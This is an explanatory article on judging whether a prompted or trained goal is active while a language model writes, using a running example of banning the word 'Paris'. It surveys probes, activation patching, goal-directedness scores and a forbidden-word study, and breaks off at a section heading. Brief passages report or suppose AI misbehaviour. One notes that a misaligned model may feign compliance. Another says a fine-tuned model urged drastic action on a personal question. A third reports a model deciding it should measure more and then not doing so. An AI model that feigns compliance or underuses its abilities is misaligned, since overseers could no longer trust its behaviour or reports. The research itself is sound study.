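# How to tell whether a goal or constraint is active while a language model generates text

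## What it means for a goal to be active while a model writes

A language model is a neural network that continues text. People mostly use these models by giving them instructions, and most instructions set some condition on the output, such as answering a question, staying under a word limit, or leaving out a certain word. It is usually easy to check whether the finished text meets the condition. It is harder to tell whether the condition affected how the model produced the text, because the text can meet the condition by luck, or break it even though the model was in some sense working towards it.

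A *goal* is any condition on the output that a model may be steering towards, whether it comes from the user's prompt or from training. A *constraint* is a goal that an output either meets or breaks. A *verifier* is a fixed rule or program that decides whether, or how far, an output satisfies a goal. For example, a user might write, "Describe the capital of France in at most 30 words, without using the word Paris." This prompt contains a task and two constraints. One verifier can count the words and another can search for "Paris", but a person or another model has to judge whether the text describes the right city.

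Real experiments have used tasks similar to this example. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) opens with almost the same request, then studies 2,500 prompts that each have one obvious single-word answer, which the instruction forbids. In *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026), models played the party game Taboo in Italian, describing a word in at most 30 words while avoiding a list of others.

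### One token at a time

Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Andreas's *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) formally describes a language model as a conditional distribution p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), which gives the probability of each possible next token based on all the tokens so far. The small Gemma model in the Taboo experiments assigns probabilities to 262,145 possible tokens.

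A decoding rule then picks one of them. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it sometimes picks an unlikely token. The University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture slides give the example "The city of Paris is", which greedy decoding continues with "the capital of France" and unrestricted sampling with "accordion Tuesday gravel".

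The model adds the chosen token to the text and runs the whole calculation again. A thirty-word answer therefore takes a few dozen calculations. Each produces only a list of probabilities, so the ban on "Paris" can influence the answer only by changing those lists. If the ban cuts the probability of "Paris" as the first word from 90% to 30%, a sampled answer will still begin with "Paris" three times in ten.

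### Layers, the residual stream and the stored prompt

The standard design for a language model is the transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe as follows. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more. A layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on one token position at a time. Neither part replaces the vector. Each reads it and adds something to it, so that at any one position

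h(l) = h(l − 1) + a(l) + f(l),

where h(l) is the vector after layer l, and a(l) and f(l) are the contributions of attention and of the feed-forward part. This running sum is the *residual stream*. After the last layer the model compares the vector at the latest position with every token in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities.

The attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel. At each position, each head computes a query, a key and a value vector from the residual stream. It scores how much position i should draw on an earlier position j by taking the dot product of i's query and j's key and dividing it by the square root of the number of entries in each of these two vectors. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values.

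A token's keys and values do not change once the model has processed it, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of computing them again at every step. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) aims to show that this cache carries no information beyond what is in the residual stream.

The store lets the ban affect later parts of an answer. By the twentieth token of the description, the words "without using the word Paris" are far back in the text, but their keys and values are still available at every layer, and any head whose query matches them can add their content to the current residual stream. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) makes the general point that attention heads many layers later can recover what the model stored at an earlier token position. The answer so far is the only other influence on the next token, and it acts through the same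 store.

A transformer has no running memory that it updates from token to token. Each attention read uses up a layer, so a state that forms in a late layer cannot be carried far along the text. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) proposes that models work around this limit by repeatedly rereading the goal from the prompt and comparing it with the progress so far. If this is right, a goal can stay active through a whole answer without any internal state lasting that long.

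### Three tools for looking inside

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute. For the ban on "Paris", a probe might use the residual stream at the tenth token of an answer to predict whether the prompt had forbidden the word.

*Activation patching* replaces an internal activation in one run with the activation from another run to see how the output changes. If a vector from a run with the ban makes "Paris" less likely in a run without the ban, that vector carries some of the ban's effect.

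A *steering vector* is a direction that an experimenter adds to a model's activations to push the output towards or away from a property. Candussio and colleagues changed each activation vector h at one layer of Gemma to h + α‖h‖d. Here d is the average of the directions associated with the forbidden words, and ‖h‖ is the length of h. The coefficient α sets the strength of the push and directs it away from those words.

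### Satisfied and active

A goal is *satisfied* when the verifier passes the output, whatever the reason. It is *active* when it influences how the model produces the output. Either can be true without the other, as the ban on "Paris" shows.

| | The output satisfies the ban | The output breaks the ban |
|---|---|---|
| **The ban is active** | Active and satisfied. The ban cuts the probability of "Paris" as first word from 90% to 1%, and the model writes: "A city on the Seine known for the Eiffel Tower, the Louvre and its cafés." | Active but failed. The ban cuts the probability from 90% to 60%, and the draw still lands on the word: "Paris, on the Seine, is the seat of the French government." |
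| **The ban is not active** | Satisfied by accident. The ban changes nothing, and the model was going to open this way regardless: "A city on the Seine known for the Eiffel Tower, the Louvre and its cafés." | Neither. "Paris" has a probability of 90% with the ban and 90% without it: "Paris, on the Seine, is the seat of the French government." |

Each text appears in both rows, so nobody who sees only the text can tell which row it belongs to. The percentages are invented. The example uses a drop in probability as the sign that a goal is active because a drop is easy to picture. Rival criteria would separate the rows differently.

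Models often satisfy constraints by accident. When Candussio and colleagues gave models the Taboo word without the list of forbidden words, between 24.7% and 34.0% of the descriptions still obeyed the rules, depending on the model, even though Taboo cards forbid the words that come to mind first. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) tested bans on concepts and found that models mentioned the concept in only 10.0% of outputs when the prompt left it out, so the other 90% would have passed the verifier without any ban in the prompt.

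An instruction can affect a model even when the model violates it. Rana examined prompts where the forbidden word had a probability of at least 0.8 without the ban, and where the model used the word despite the ban. The ban still lowered the word's probability by 0.19 on average. In 27% of all failures, however, the ban made the forbidden word more likely, so the instruction did affect the model, but in the opposite direction from the one intended.

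Software outside the network can also satisfy a constraint. In another of the Taboo conditions, the decoding program set the score of every forbidden token to minus infinity, so the model could not produce it. Gemma's descriptions then complied 98.5% of the time, and they would have done so whether or not the network's own computation represented the ban. The compliance rate therefore doesn't show whether the constraint was active in the model.

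The table applies to one goal at a time. The sentence about the Seine also satisfies the 30-word limit, but it may do so by accident even when the ban is active, because a model asked for a short description might well stop after one sentence.

### At work now, or standing by

Philosophers distinguish *occurrent* attitudes, which are active at a given time, from *dispositional* ones, which are inactive until something triggers them. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) applies this distinction to neural networks, placing occurrent attitudes in the activations and dispositional ones in the weights, the numbers that training sets. Its example of a dispositional attitude is the belief that Paris is the capital of France, which a person holds even while asleep.

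A model told not to write "Paris" may be acting on the ban at one token and only disposed to act on it at another. After "A city on the", the obvious next word is "Seine", and "Paris" has almost no chance with or without the ban. After "The Louvre, in central", "Paris" is the natural next word, so the ban has to take effect there if it is going to work. A model might do nothing about the ban at the first point and still be disposed to make "Paris" less likely at the second.

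Rana defines *semantic pressure* as the probability that the answer's first word is the forbidden word when the prompt contains no ban. In cases where the model complied, adding the ban lowered that probability by an average of 0.02 when the pressure was below 0.2, and by 0.90 when it was at least 0.8. The probability was already low in the low-pressure cases, so the small drop there does not show that the model disregarded the ban.

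A ban stated in the prompt does not fit neatly into Chalmers's division. The keys and values computed from it are activations, and they stay in the cache even at tokens where no attention head reads them, but the model's disposition to act on them is in its weights. So anyone who calls the ban active has to say whether it only needs to be available or must be in use at the current token.

The definition of "active" affects how many goals a model can be said to have at once. Goals are *jointly held* when they are active over the same stretch of one generation, rather than one after another. The word limit need not change anything at the fifth word but must change something by the thirtieth, whereas the ban may matter most at the first. The two may rarely overlap if a goal is active only when it influences the current token, but they overlap throughout if being ready to influence the text is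 enough.

### Goals from the prompt and goals from training

If a goal is stated in the prompt, an experimenter can delete the words that state it and run the model again. This isn't possible when the goal comes from training. Suppose a company trained a model to avoid the word "Paris" in every text. The model might then describe the French capital without naming it, even though the prompt contained no ban. The natural comparison would be with a copy of the model that had not gone through that training.

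Sen Sharma and colleagues examined a Qwen model that researchers had trained further on risky financial advice, which also changed its answers to unrelated questions. In one test prompt, a user said she had had enough of her husband and asked what to do. The researchers used a tool that describes a model's internal activations in words. Just before the reply began, it produced text urging drastic action, while for the original model it produced something milder. These are single examples, and the descriptions did not always match the replies.

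A model's output is an especially poor guide to the goals it learned in training. A system with misaligned objectives may look compliant because compliance is useful to it, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out. Prompted and trained goals are also not fully separate, because a ban stated in a prompt affects only a model that training has made responsive to instructions.

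Andreas gave an early account of how a program that only predicts text could have goals. Human authors write with beliefs, desires and intentions, so inferring what sort of author wrote a text helps a model predict how it continues. He claimed that models sometimes form partial representations of the author's state, which then affect what the models write. On this account, a model has goals in a narrow, simulated sense for as long as the context calls for an author who has them, but the model as a whole need not have any.

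He illustrated this with a toy experiment, training a small network on 10,000 artificial documents written by three types of author with different beliefs. A probe on the network's state at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When he set the starting state to the average for one type, the network produced that type's statements 89% of the time. The network was recurrent, an older design that carries a state forward from token to token, so the result does not transfer directly to transformers. The evidence he cites for desires is weaker than the evidence for beliefs because it concerns only the output. On questions that invite a popular wrong answer, a prompt describing a careful and truthful professor raised the share of truthful answers from about 38% to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to below 20%.

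### Four candidate criteria

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) sorts attempts to detect goals into behavioural ones, which observe what a system does, and mechanistic ones, which look for the goal in the system's internal states. It concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. There are four more specific criteria for whether a goal is active during generation.

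1. Influence on the output. A goal is active if its presence changes what the model is likely to write, compared with a matched case without it. For the ban, one would compare the probability of "Paris" with and without the words "without using the word Paris".
2. A lasting internal representation. A goal is active if something inside the model stands for it over the relevant stretch of text and the model uses it. One would look for a trace of the ban in the residual stream at token after token of the description, and then interfere with that trace to see whether "Paris" returns.
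3. Correspondence with a causal model. A goal is active if the network's internal workings match a simple diagram of causes in which the goal is one of the variables. The diagram might run from "forbidden word" and "words left" to "next word", and one would check whether changing the matching part of the network has the effect that the diagram predicts.
4. Robustness to perturbation. A goal is active if its effect survives a stated collection of changes. One might reword the ban, put a page of other text between the instruction and the answer, or start the answer with "The capital of France is" and see whether the model still avoids the word.

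## Stating the goal and the comparison before testing

Under any of the four criteria, the verdict depends on five choices made before the first run: what exactly the goal is, what to compare it with, which stretch of text the claim covers, where the goal comes from, and how large an effect counts. An experimenter who makes these choices after seeing the outputs can usually find some interpretation in which the goal was active.

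### Five choices

The goal's content has to be written as a verifier, because the instruction "without using the word Paris" doesn't settle whether "Parisian" breaks the ban. A program that searches for the letters p-a-r-i-s rejects it, and one that compares whole words accepts it. It is also unclear whether "tree-lined" counts as one word or two towards the word limit, and whether an opening remark such as "Here is a description:" counts at all. Experimenters usually go wrong by deciding these cases while reading the outputs, when they already know which decision would help. Small differences in content matter because they can call for different behaviour. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) gives the example of a rat that is after a big yellow cheese and a small blue one, and that would act differently if the small one were pink. Similarly, a model can still write "the City of Light"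 if it avoids only the letters, but not if it avoids every name for the city.

The *contrast condition* is the matched case without the goal, which an experimenter uses to measure the goal's effect. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues had the language model GPT-OSS-20B find its way across a grid with two equally short routes to the target, one of which had a useless key on it. They also ran the model on the same grid without the key. It reached the target in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it. Without the matched grid, they could not have asked whether the key made that difference.

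Researchers can build the contrasting prompt in three ways. The simplest is to delete the instruction, but deleting "without using the word Paris" also shortens the prompt and removes a mention of "Paris", which might affect the output by itself. Replacing the instruction with a neutral phrase of equal length avoids the first problem, and the phrase can also keep the key word, as "for readers living outside Paris" does. Reversing the instruction, for example to "making sure to say Paris", produces the largest gap but is the easiest to misread. Suppose the model names the city in 60% of answers with no instruction, 10% under the ban and 100% under the reversed instruction. Of the 90-point gap between the ban and the reversal, the ban accounts for 50 points and the reversed instruction for the other 40.

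A claim must also specify the stretch of text it covers. Arike, Donoway and colleagues warn in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* that even a well-specified goal may shift gradually when a model works alone for a long time, so evidence from the start of a run does not show that the goal is still active at the end. An effect on the first word does not establish an effect on the whole answer. Averaging over every token can make a real effect look negligible, because the average includes many positions where "Paris" was never likely.

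The source of the goal matters because training can produce the same behaviour as the prompt, or work against it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* that developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short. The 30-word limit might then have no effect on a 25-word description. Training may also explain another result from the grid experiments. When Arghal and colleagues removed a locked door but left its key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

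The last choice is the threshold for calling the goal active, which needs both a minimum effect and a number of runs. A drop of half a percentage point can be statistically significant if there are enough runs, but still be too small to matter. Chance can also produce a sizable difference when there are too few runs. The four-point difference in the key experiment comes from 100 pairs of runs, which is too few to rule out chance.

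Here is one way to make the five choices for the running case. In each test, the rest of the prompt, including the other constraint, stays the same.

| | The ban on "Paris" | The 30-word limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Content** | An answer fails if the letters "paris" appear anywhere in it, in capitals or not. | An answer fails if it has more than 30 words, counting by spaces and including any opening remark. |
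| **Contrast** | "for readers living outside Paris" replaces "without using the word Paris". | "for a class of 30" replaces "in at most 30 words". |
| **Stretch** | All tokens at which "Paris" would have a probability of at least 5% under the contrast prompt. | All sentence ends from the 15th word on, where the model can stop or continue. |
| **Source** | The prompt. | The prompt. Any trained habit of brevity is present in both conditions. |
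| **Threshold** | The probability of "Paris" at those tokens falls by at least 20 points on average, over 500 answers. | The probability of stopping at those points rises by at least 20 points on average, over 500 answers. |

These thresholds are conventions for testing whether a goal or constraint influences the output. A test of whether the model represents it internally would need a threshold in other units, such as probe accuracy.

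### Telling an inactive goal from an inability

A model that goes over the limit with a 34-word answer may have ignored the limit, or it may have tried to follow it and miscounted. The experimenter can compare this answer with one from the contrast condition, where the prompt sets no limit. If the same model writes 90 words there, the limit was active and the model is poor at counting. If it writes 34 words in both conditions, the experimenter needs a separate test of ability, such as asking the model to count the words in finished descriptions. If the model counts well but still doesn't shorten its answer, that is fair evidence that the limit was inactive. If it can't count, its output doesn't show whether the limit was active.

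An experimenter can also look inside the model for the source of a failure. Arghal and colleagues trained a probe to reconstruct GPT-OSS-20B's internal map of a grid from its activations, including the positions of the model, the target and the walls. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one, ranging from 37.4% to 88.4% across grid sizes and wall densities. In those cases the model may well have been heading for the target with a bad map. Some of the agreement must be luck, though, because there are only four possible moves and even a scrambled map would sometimes make a wrong move look right.

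### Measuring performance against ability

Everitt and colleagues build the distinction into a score. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and R(π) is the total reward that the policy earns on the task. Their Definition 3.1 is

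GD = (E[R(π)] − E[R(π₀)]) / (max E[R(π*)] − E[R(π₀)]),

where E stands for the average, π₀ chooses actions at random, and the maximum covers every policy π* with the same relevant capabilities as the model. A score of 1 means that the model makes full use of what it can do, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. A negative score is worse than chance, while a score above 1 shows that the experimenter has misjudged the model's capabilities.

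Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of five blocks, whose heights are random values between 5 and 10 cm. Two blocks picked at random add up to 15 cm on average, and the two tallest add up to 17.5 cm. If the model can estimate heights well enough to average 17 cm, but its towers average 16.4 cm, its goal-directedness is (16.4 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.7. Comparing it with a perfect builder would give (16.4 − 15) / (17.5 − 15) = 0.56, which is lower because it also reflects the model's limited skill at estimating heights.

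The denominator requires an estimate of what the model could do, and Everitt and colleagues used subtasks to get one. In their simulated world, Blocksworld, a model can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. They first asked each model just to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated the tower task 10,000 times, each time adding one of these errors to each block's true height, picking the two blocks with the highest estimates, and recording their true combined height. Other tasks asked the model to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, and in some versions to build them while random events disturbed its actions.

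They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not make full use of their capabilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and on the tasks that required measuring, their shortfall was too small to be sure it was real. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them.

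The score also differed from plain performance. No model was perfect at planning and then building two towers, but the two leading models scored very high on this task because they used nearly all the skill they had. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored lower because they built almost perfectly when building was all they had to do, but did no better than the others on the whole task. The ranking of models stayed roughly the same across tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its capabilities allowed. *GDM paper*, a forum comment on this work, puts the two leaders above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%, and concludes that the measure has little room left to separate newer models.

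A low score could instead mean that skill at the parts does not add up to skill at the whole. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in language model agents, finds that agents which get most individual steps right often fail the complete task. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) offers a theoretical reason. In the worst case, the chance of failure grows in proportion to the number of steps, and a low error rate on isolated steps does not guarantee success when a model has to combine them. The simulation covers part of this problem by carrying the measured errors through to the final result, but it does not cover errors that become more common when a step is part of a larger task.

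Everitt and colleagues tested one such cause, the length of the text. They led the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation, and the models generally did better than on the undivided task, so length was not the full explanation. The shortage of measurements is stronger evidence that the stated goal was inactive, since any of the models could have taken another reading, but it doesn't show this conclusively. A trained preference for finishing quickly could have competed with the stated goal, and the researchers' measure covers only the goal in the prompt.

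With the ban on "Paris", text made of randomly drawn tokens would almost never contain the word, so the random baseline π₀ would satisfy the ban nearly every time and the denominator would be close to zero. Replacing π₀ with the model's behaviour in the contrast condition would make the measure workable. The result would then be the share of the possible improvement that the instruction produced.

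### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) takes a different approach, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does. The paper's measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), quantifies how much attributing the goal helps us predict the system's behavior.

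They illustrate it with a mouse in the middle of a small grid. A piece of cheese is equally likely to be on its left or right, and the mouse can tell which. It moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The calculation has four steps.

1. Choose a decision, an outcome and a utility function. Here the decision is the direction of the move, and the utility is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. The mouse's average utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.
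2. For each average utility that a mouse could reach, find the policy that reaches it while being as random as possible in every other respect. This gives a family of imaginary mice, some better than others at pursuing the cheese. Each picks a direction with a probability proportional to exp(βU), where U is the utility of going that way. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and as β grows the mouse goes for the cheese more reliably.
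3. Find the imaginary mouse that best predicts the real one, scoring each by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the real mouse did. The best has β = ln 2 and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Its score is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.
4. Subtract the score of a coin toss, which is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

A mouse that always found the cheese would have a MEG of 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two options. In general,

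MEG = max E[ Σ (log π′(D | what the agent observes) − log(1/n)) ],

where the sum covers all the decisions D, n is the number of options at each, π′ is one of the maximally random policies from step 2, and the average is over what the real agent does.

A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because the utility function predicts that behaviour equally well with its sign reversed. MacDermott and colleagues mention the option of making the score negative for policies that do worse than chance. A test of the ban would need that correction, since a ban can make a model more likely to use the forbidden word.

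The measure also gives low scores for reaching easy goals. In another experiment, the agent had to reach a target region in a 4-by-10 grid, and the researchers enlarged the region in stages. The best policy's score fell as the region grew, because more policies would have reached it and success was weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing it. The 30-word limit is an easy goal in the same sense.

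Free text rarely meets the requirements for calculating MEG. The experimenter must be able to run other policies in the same environment and record what follows, and must choose outcomes that are distinct from the actions. In the grid, moving left is distinct from getting the cheese, but in a written answer the words are both the action and the outcome. If the set of utility functions is broad enough, any deterministic policy is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues expect little insight from applying MEG to a language model's own text. Size is also a problem, because a mouse with two options is much easier to model than a network that chooses from a whole vocabulary at every token.

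An experimenter could simplify the problem by treating each answer as a single choice between using "Paris" and avoiding it. A model that avoids the word in 95% of answers then has a MEG of 0.49 for the goal of avoiding it, whether or not the prompt bans the word. MEG measures how well a goal describes the behaviour, so the experimenter still has to compute it with and without the instruction to find out whether the instruction was active.

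### The objection that goals depend on the observer

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, by Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard, argues that measures like these record only how well a chosen formal model fits a system. Their main example is the mouse. If the grid contains no cheese, every route is equally good, and a mouse wandering at random looks the same as one searching. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, how the experimenter sets up the model determines whether the mouse counts as pursuing the hole. Adding a second mouse that competes for the cheese makes the calculation impractical, because each mouse's best move depends on its guess about the other.

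The empty grid and the black hole are less serious problems than they seem. When nothing the mouse does affects the outcome, its MEG is zero. The denominator in Definition 3.1 is also zero, so the score it defines is undefined. A sensible reading is that the test has no power there and the experimenter needs a different test.

Rajcic and Søgaard also raise a deeper problem: a goal can be described at many levels of detail. A mouse that heads for the cheese might want this piece or any piece, to eat now or to keep for later, and each added detail gives a slightly different goal. They see no general way to tell these goals apart without definitions too precise to be practical.

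Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) defend a broader version of the claim in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. An observer can describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees as having the goal of 20 degrees, and a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill. The observer needs some further principle to rule out such goals as meaningless, and Abel and colleagues argue that the choice of principle is arbitrary.

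Some researchers who measure goal-directedness accept this. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, build on Dennett's position, which they take to mean that no observer-independent fact settles whether a system is goal-directed. One version of their measure considers the probability of getting a policy by drawing a reward function at random and finding a nearly optimal policy for it. It compares this with the probability of getting the same policy by drawing policies at random. The ratio of the two indicates whether the policy looks as if it serves some goal, but it doesn't identify the goal, so it couldn't distinguish the ban from the word limit.

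The measures are relative, but that doesn't make them empty. A car's speed is also relative to a frame of reference, but once everyone agrees to measure it against the road, the car either exceeds the limit or doesn't. The five choices in the table set the standard for the ban in the same way. If an experimenter fixes them and the probability of "Paris" then falls by only three points, the claim that the ban was active is false by the experimenter's own standard.

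Researchers can also treat goals as an observer's description and still study them precisely. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) treats attributing goals as an optional perspective and aims to formalise it mathematically. Some perspectives are still better than others. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) holds that goals exist only relative to the variables an observer chooses, but warns that an observer who sees purpose everywhere will predict badly. Abel and colleagues likewise suggest that predictive power could be one basis for choosing a frame.

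The thermostat example is a problem mainly for someone who infers a system's goal by watching it, since many goals fit the same behaviour. An experimenter testing the ban starts with a named goal, removes it from the prompt and observes what changes. That doesn't fully answer the point about granularity. To tell a ban on the letters from a ban on every name for the city, the experimenter needs cases where the two verifiers give different results, such as answers that could naturally include "the City of Light". If the verifiers give the same result for every answer in the test, the test supports both versions of the goal equally.

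Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures only in suitable settings. The reply therefore supports a narrower claim than "the model has the goal of avoiding Paris". Two experimenters who choose different contrast conditions may reach opposite conclusions about the same ban, and both may be right about their own comparison.

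## Testing whether the goal changes the output

An experimenter can test the first criterion, influence on the output, by adding the goal and measuring how much the model's next-token probabilities change or how much more often the output satisfies the goal.

### Divergence and signed influence

Take a single token. The experimenter gives the model the prompt with the ban on "Paris" and then the contrast prompt, follows each with the same text so far, and compares the two lists of next-token probabilities. The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

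D = Σ p₁(v) log (p₁(v) / p₀(v)),

where p₁(v) is the probability of token v with the goal in the prompt, p₀(v) is its probability without the goal, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. D is zero when the two lists are identical and positive otherwise.

The divergences at successive tokens add up over a whole answer. *Prompt Baking* (2024), which trains a prompt's effect into a model's weights, estimates the total by sampling answers from the prompted model, summing D over the tokens of each answer, and averaging these sums across answers.

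*Signed influence* is the change in satisfaction that the goal's presence causes:

SI = E[V with the goal] − E[V in the contrast condition],

where V is the verifier's score for the output, from 0 to 1, and E is the average over answers. For a constraint, this is the difference between two pass rates. If 40% of descriptions avoid "Paris" under the contrast prompt and 90% avoid it under the ban, the ban's signed influence is +0.5.

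Divergence alone is too weak a test, partly because it doesn't show whether a token's probability rose or fell. Suppose "Paris" has a probability of 50% without the ban, and the other tokens always share the rest in the same proportions. The divergence is 0.19, using natural logarithms, whether a ban cuts that probability to 20% or raises it to 80%. The signed influences on "Paris" are +0.3 and −0.3, respectively.

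Divergence also measures every other effect of changing the prompt. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) compared a model's probabilities with and without a constraint over the first 20 tokens of its answers. In one example, the unconstrained model began an explanation with a bold heading, while the constrained one began with plain prose. Divergence at the first token would reflect that change of format even if the constraint had nothing to do with headings.

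An ordinary change of wording can serve as a control. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) measures how much a model's predictions for a text depend on who is supposed to have written it, such as the user or the assistant. For comparison, it changes one word in a sentence before the text, from "the hospital's record" to "the school's record", and does the same with 31 other word pairs. A similar control for the ban could replace "for readers living outside Paris" with "for readers living outside France". If the ban caused no more divergence than this replacement, its effect would be unremarkable. Even a larger divergence wouldn't show that the output had moved towards the goal.

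Divergence limits signed influence, which by Pinsker's inequality can't be larger than √(D/2), where D is the total divergence for the whole answer. A total near zero therefore rules out a sizeable influence on any goal, but a large total doesn't show which goal, if any, the change served.

### The forbidden-word study

Rana measured signed influence on single words in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 28 layers. Each prompt asked for exactly one English word, and the version with the goal added a sentence forbidding the obvious one. Rana used 2,500 prompts, split equally among idioms, facts, common sense, creative contexts and surreal scenarios, and accepted a prompt only if another language model, which never saw the intended word, gave that word as its best answer. Under the ban, Qwen generated one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers to each prompt, for a total of 40,000 sampled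 answers.

Rana calculates the semantic pressure, P₀, from the run without the ban:

P₀ = Σ P(spelling) × P(the word ends there, given the spelling).

The sum covers the word in lower case, capitalised and in all capitals, each with and without a space before it. The second factor excludes longer words, such as "Parisian" when the forbidden word is "Paris". P₁ is the same probability under the ban. A first word passes the verifier exactly when it isn't the forbidden word, so P₀ − P₁ is the ban's signed influence on the first word.

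The ban failed more often when the word was more tempting. Rana fitted a curve that puts the chance of a violation at 5% when P₀ is 0 and 45% when it is 1. The curve matches the averages well but predicts single prompts poorly. These are the results at the two ends of the scale:

| | P₀ below 0.2 | P₀ of at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers that broke the ban | 5% | 44% |
| Average drop, P₀ − P₁, where the greedy answer complied | 0.02 (942 prompts) | 0.90 (465 prompts) |
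| Average drop where the greedy answer broke the ban | −0.41, a rise (62 prompts) | 0.19 (438 prompts) |

With the two outcomes combined, the ban's overall influence was a drop of about 0.56 across the 903 high-pressure prompts and almost nothing across the 1,004 low-pressure ones. By the 20-point threshold proposed for the running case, the ban was clearly active under high pressure, although the model still used the forbidden word in 44% of samples.

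At equal pressure, the drop was 0.63 smaller in failures than in successes, but part of that gap comes from how Rana formed the groups. A failure is a prompt whose greedy answer contains the forbidden word. Greedy decoding picks the word only if it is still the most likely choice under the ban, so a prompt where the ban worked strongly is unlikely to count as a failure. Rana accepts this but treats the reversal at low pressure as a separate finding. The grouping probably explains most of the reversal too, because a word that starts below 0.2 will rarely become the greedy answer unless the ban has raised its probability. The informative result is that this happened in 62 of the 1,004 low-pressure prompts.

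The ban raised the word's probability in 27.2% of failures and 12.8% of successes, or about 410 of the 2,500 prompts. This supports the idea that naming a word can prime a model to use it. But the count includes rises of any size, so some may be noise. When Rana evaluated the same prompt in different batches, the probabilities differed by a median of 0.003 and once by as much as 0.18.

The model's attention weights were higher on the forbidden word in the instruction than on the words "Do not" in 89.6% of failures and 92.6% of successes. This pattern was one explanation for the failures, but it is not a sign of failure, since it was at least as common in the successes.

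### Patching the ban's effect

To find where the ban acts in the network, Rana ran the prompts from 125 successes and 125 failures with the ban. At the position where the answer begins, Rana replaced the residual stream after one layer with the one from the run without the ban. The table gives the resulting change in the forbidden word's probability, in percentage points, with layers numbered from 0 to 27.

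| Layers patched, one at a time | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0–17 | Moved by less than 1 | Moved by less than 1 |
| 18–19 | Rose by 1 to 3 | Fell by 1 at most |
| 20–23 | Rose by 1 to 6 | Fell by 5 to 14 |
| 24–25 | Rose by 2 to 7 | Fell by 14 to 15 |
| 26–27 | Rose by 24 to 38 | Fell by 11 to 14 |

When the model successfully avoids the banned word, removing the ban's trace from the last two layers brings the word back. Doing the same in the early layers has no effect, but the ban may still be present there, because the patch changes only one position and later layers can still read the ban from the keys and values stored at other positions.

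The rise of 24 percentage points at layer 26 is better evidence about location than the rise of 38 percentage points at layer 27. After layer 27, the network only converts the residual stream into probabilities, so the patch there replaces the whole prediction with the one from the run without the ban. The rise at layer 27 therefore has to equal the ban's average influence on the word's first token in those prompts.

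Rana reads the falls in the word's probability as a sign that the ban had primed the word in failures, but the falls also depend on which failures went into the test. The sample drew equally on five bands of pressure, whereas 70% of all failures had a P₀ of at least 0.8, where the ban lowered the word's probability on average. In a sample of only those prompts, patching the last layer would have raised the probability.

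Rana also calculated how much each part of each layer contributed to the word's final score. At layer 27, for high-pressure prompts under the ban, the feed-forward part raised the score more in failures (12.4 points) than in successes (9.7), and attention lowered it less (0.8 points in failures, 1.2 in successes).

The study has one author and covers one model. An earlier version contained serious errors: it counted overlapping spellings twice, patched a stored state that earlier patches had already changed, and left out the prompt format the model was trained on. Rana reran every experiment for the corrected version, but the results still need independent replication. One-word answers are also a special case. In a 30-word description, "Paris" can be a likely next word at several points, and the model has room to phrase the description without it.

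### How an active goal can show no effect

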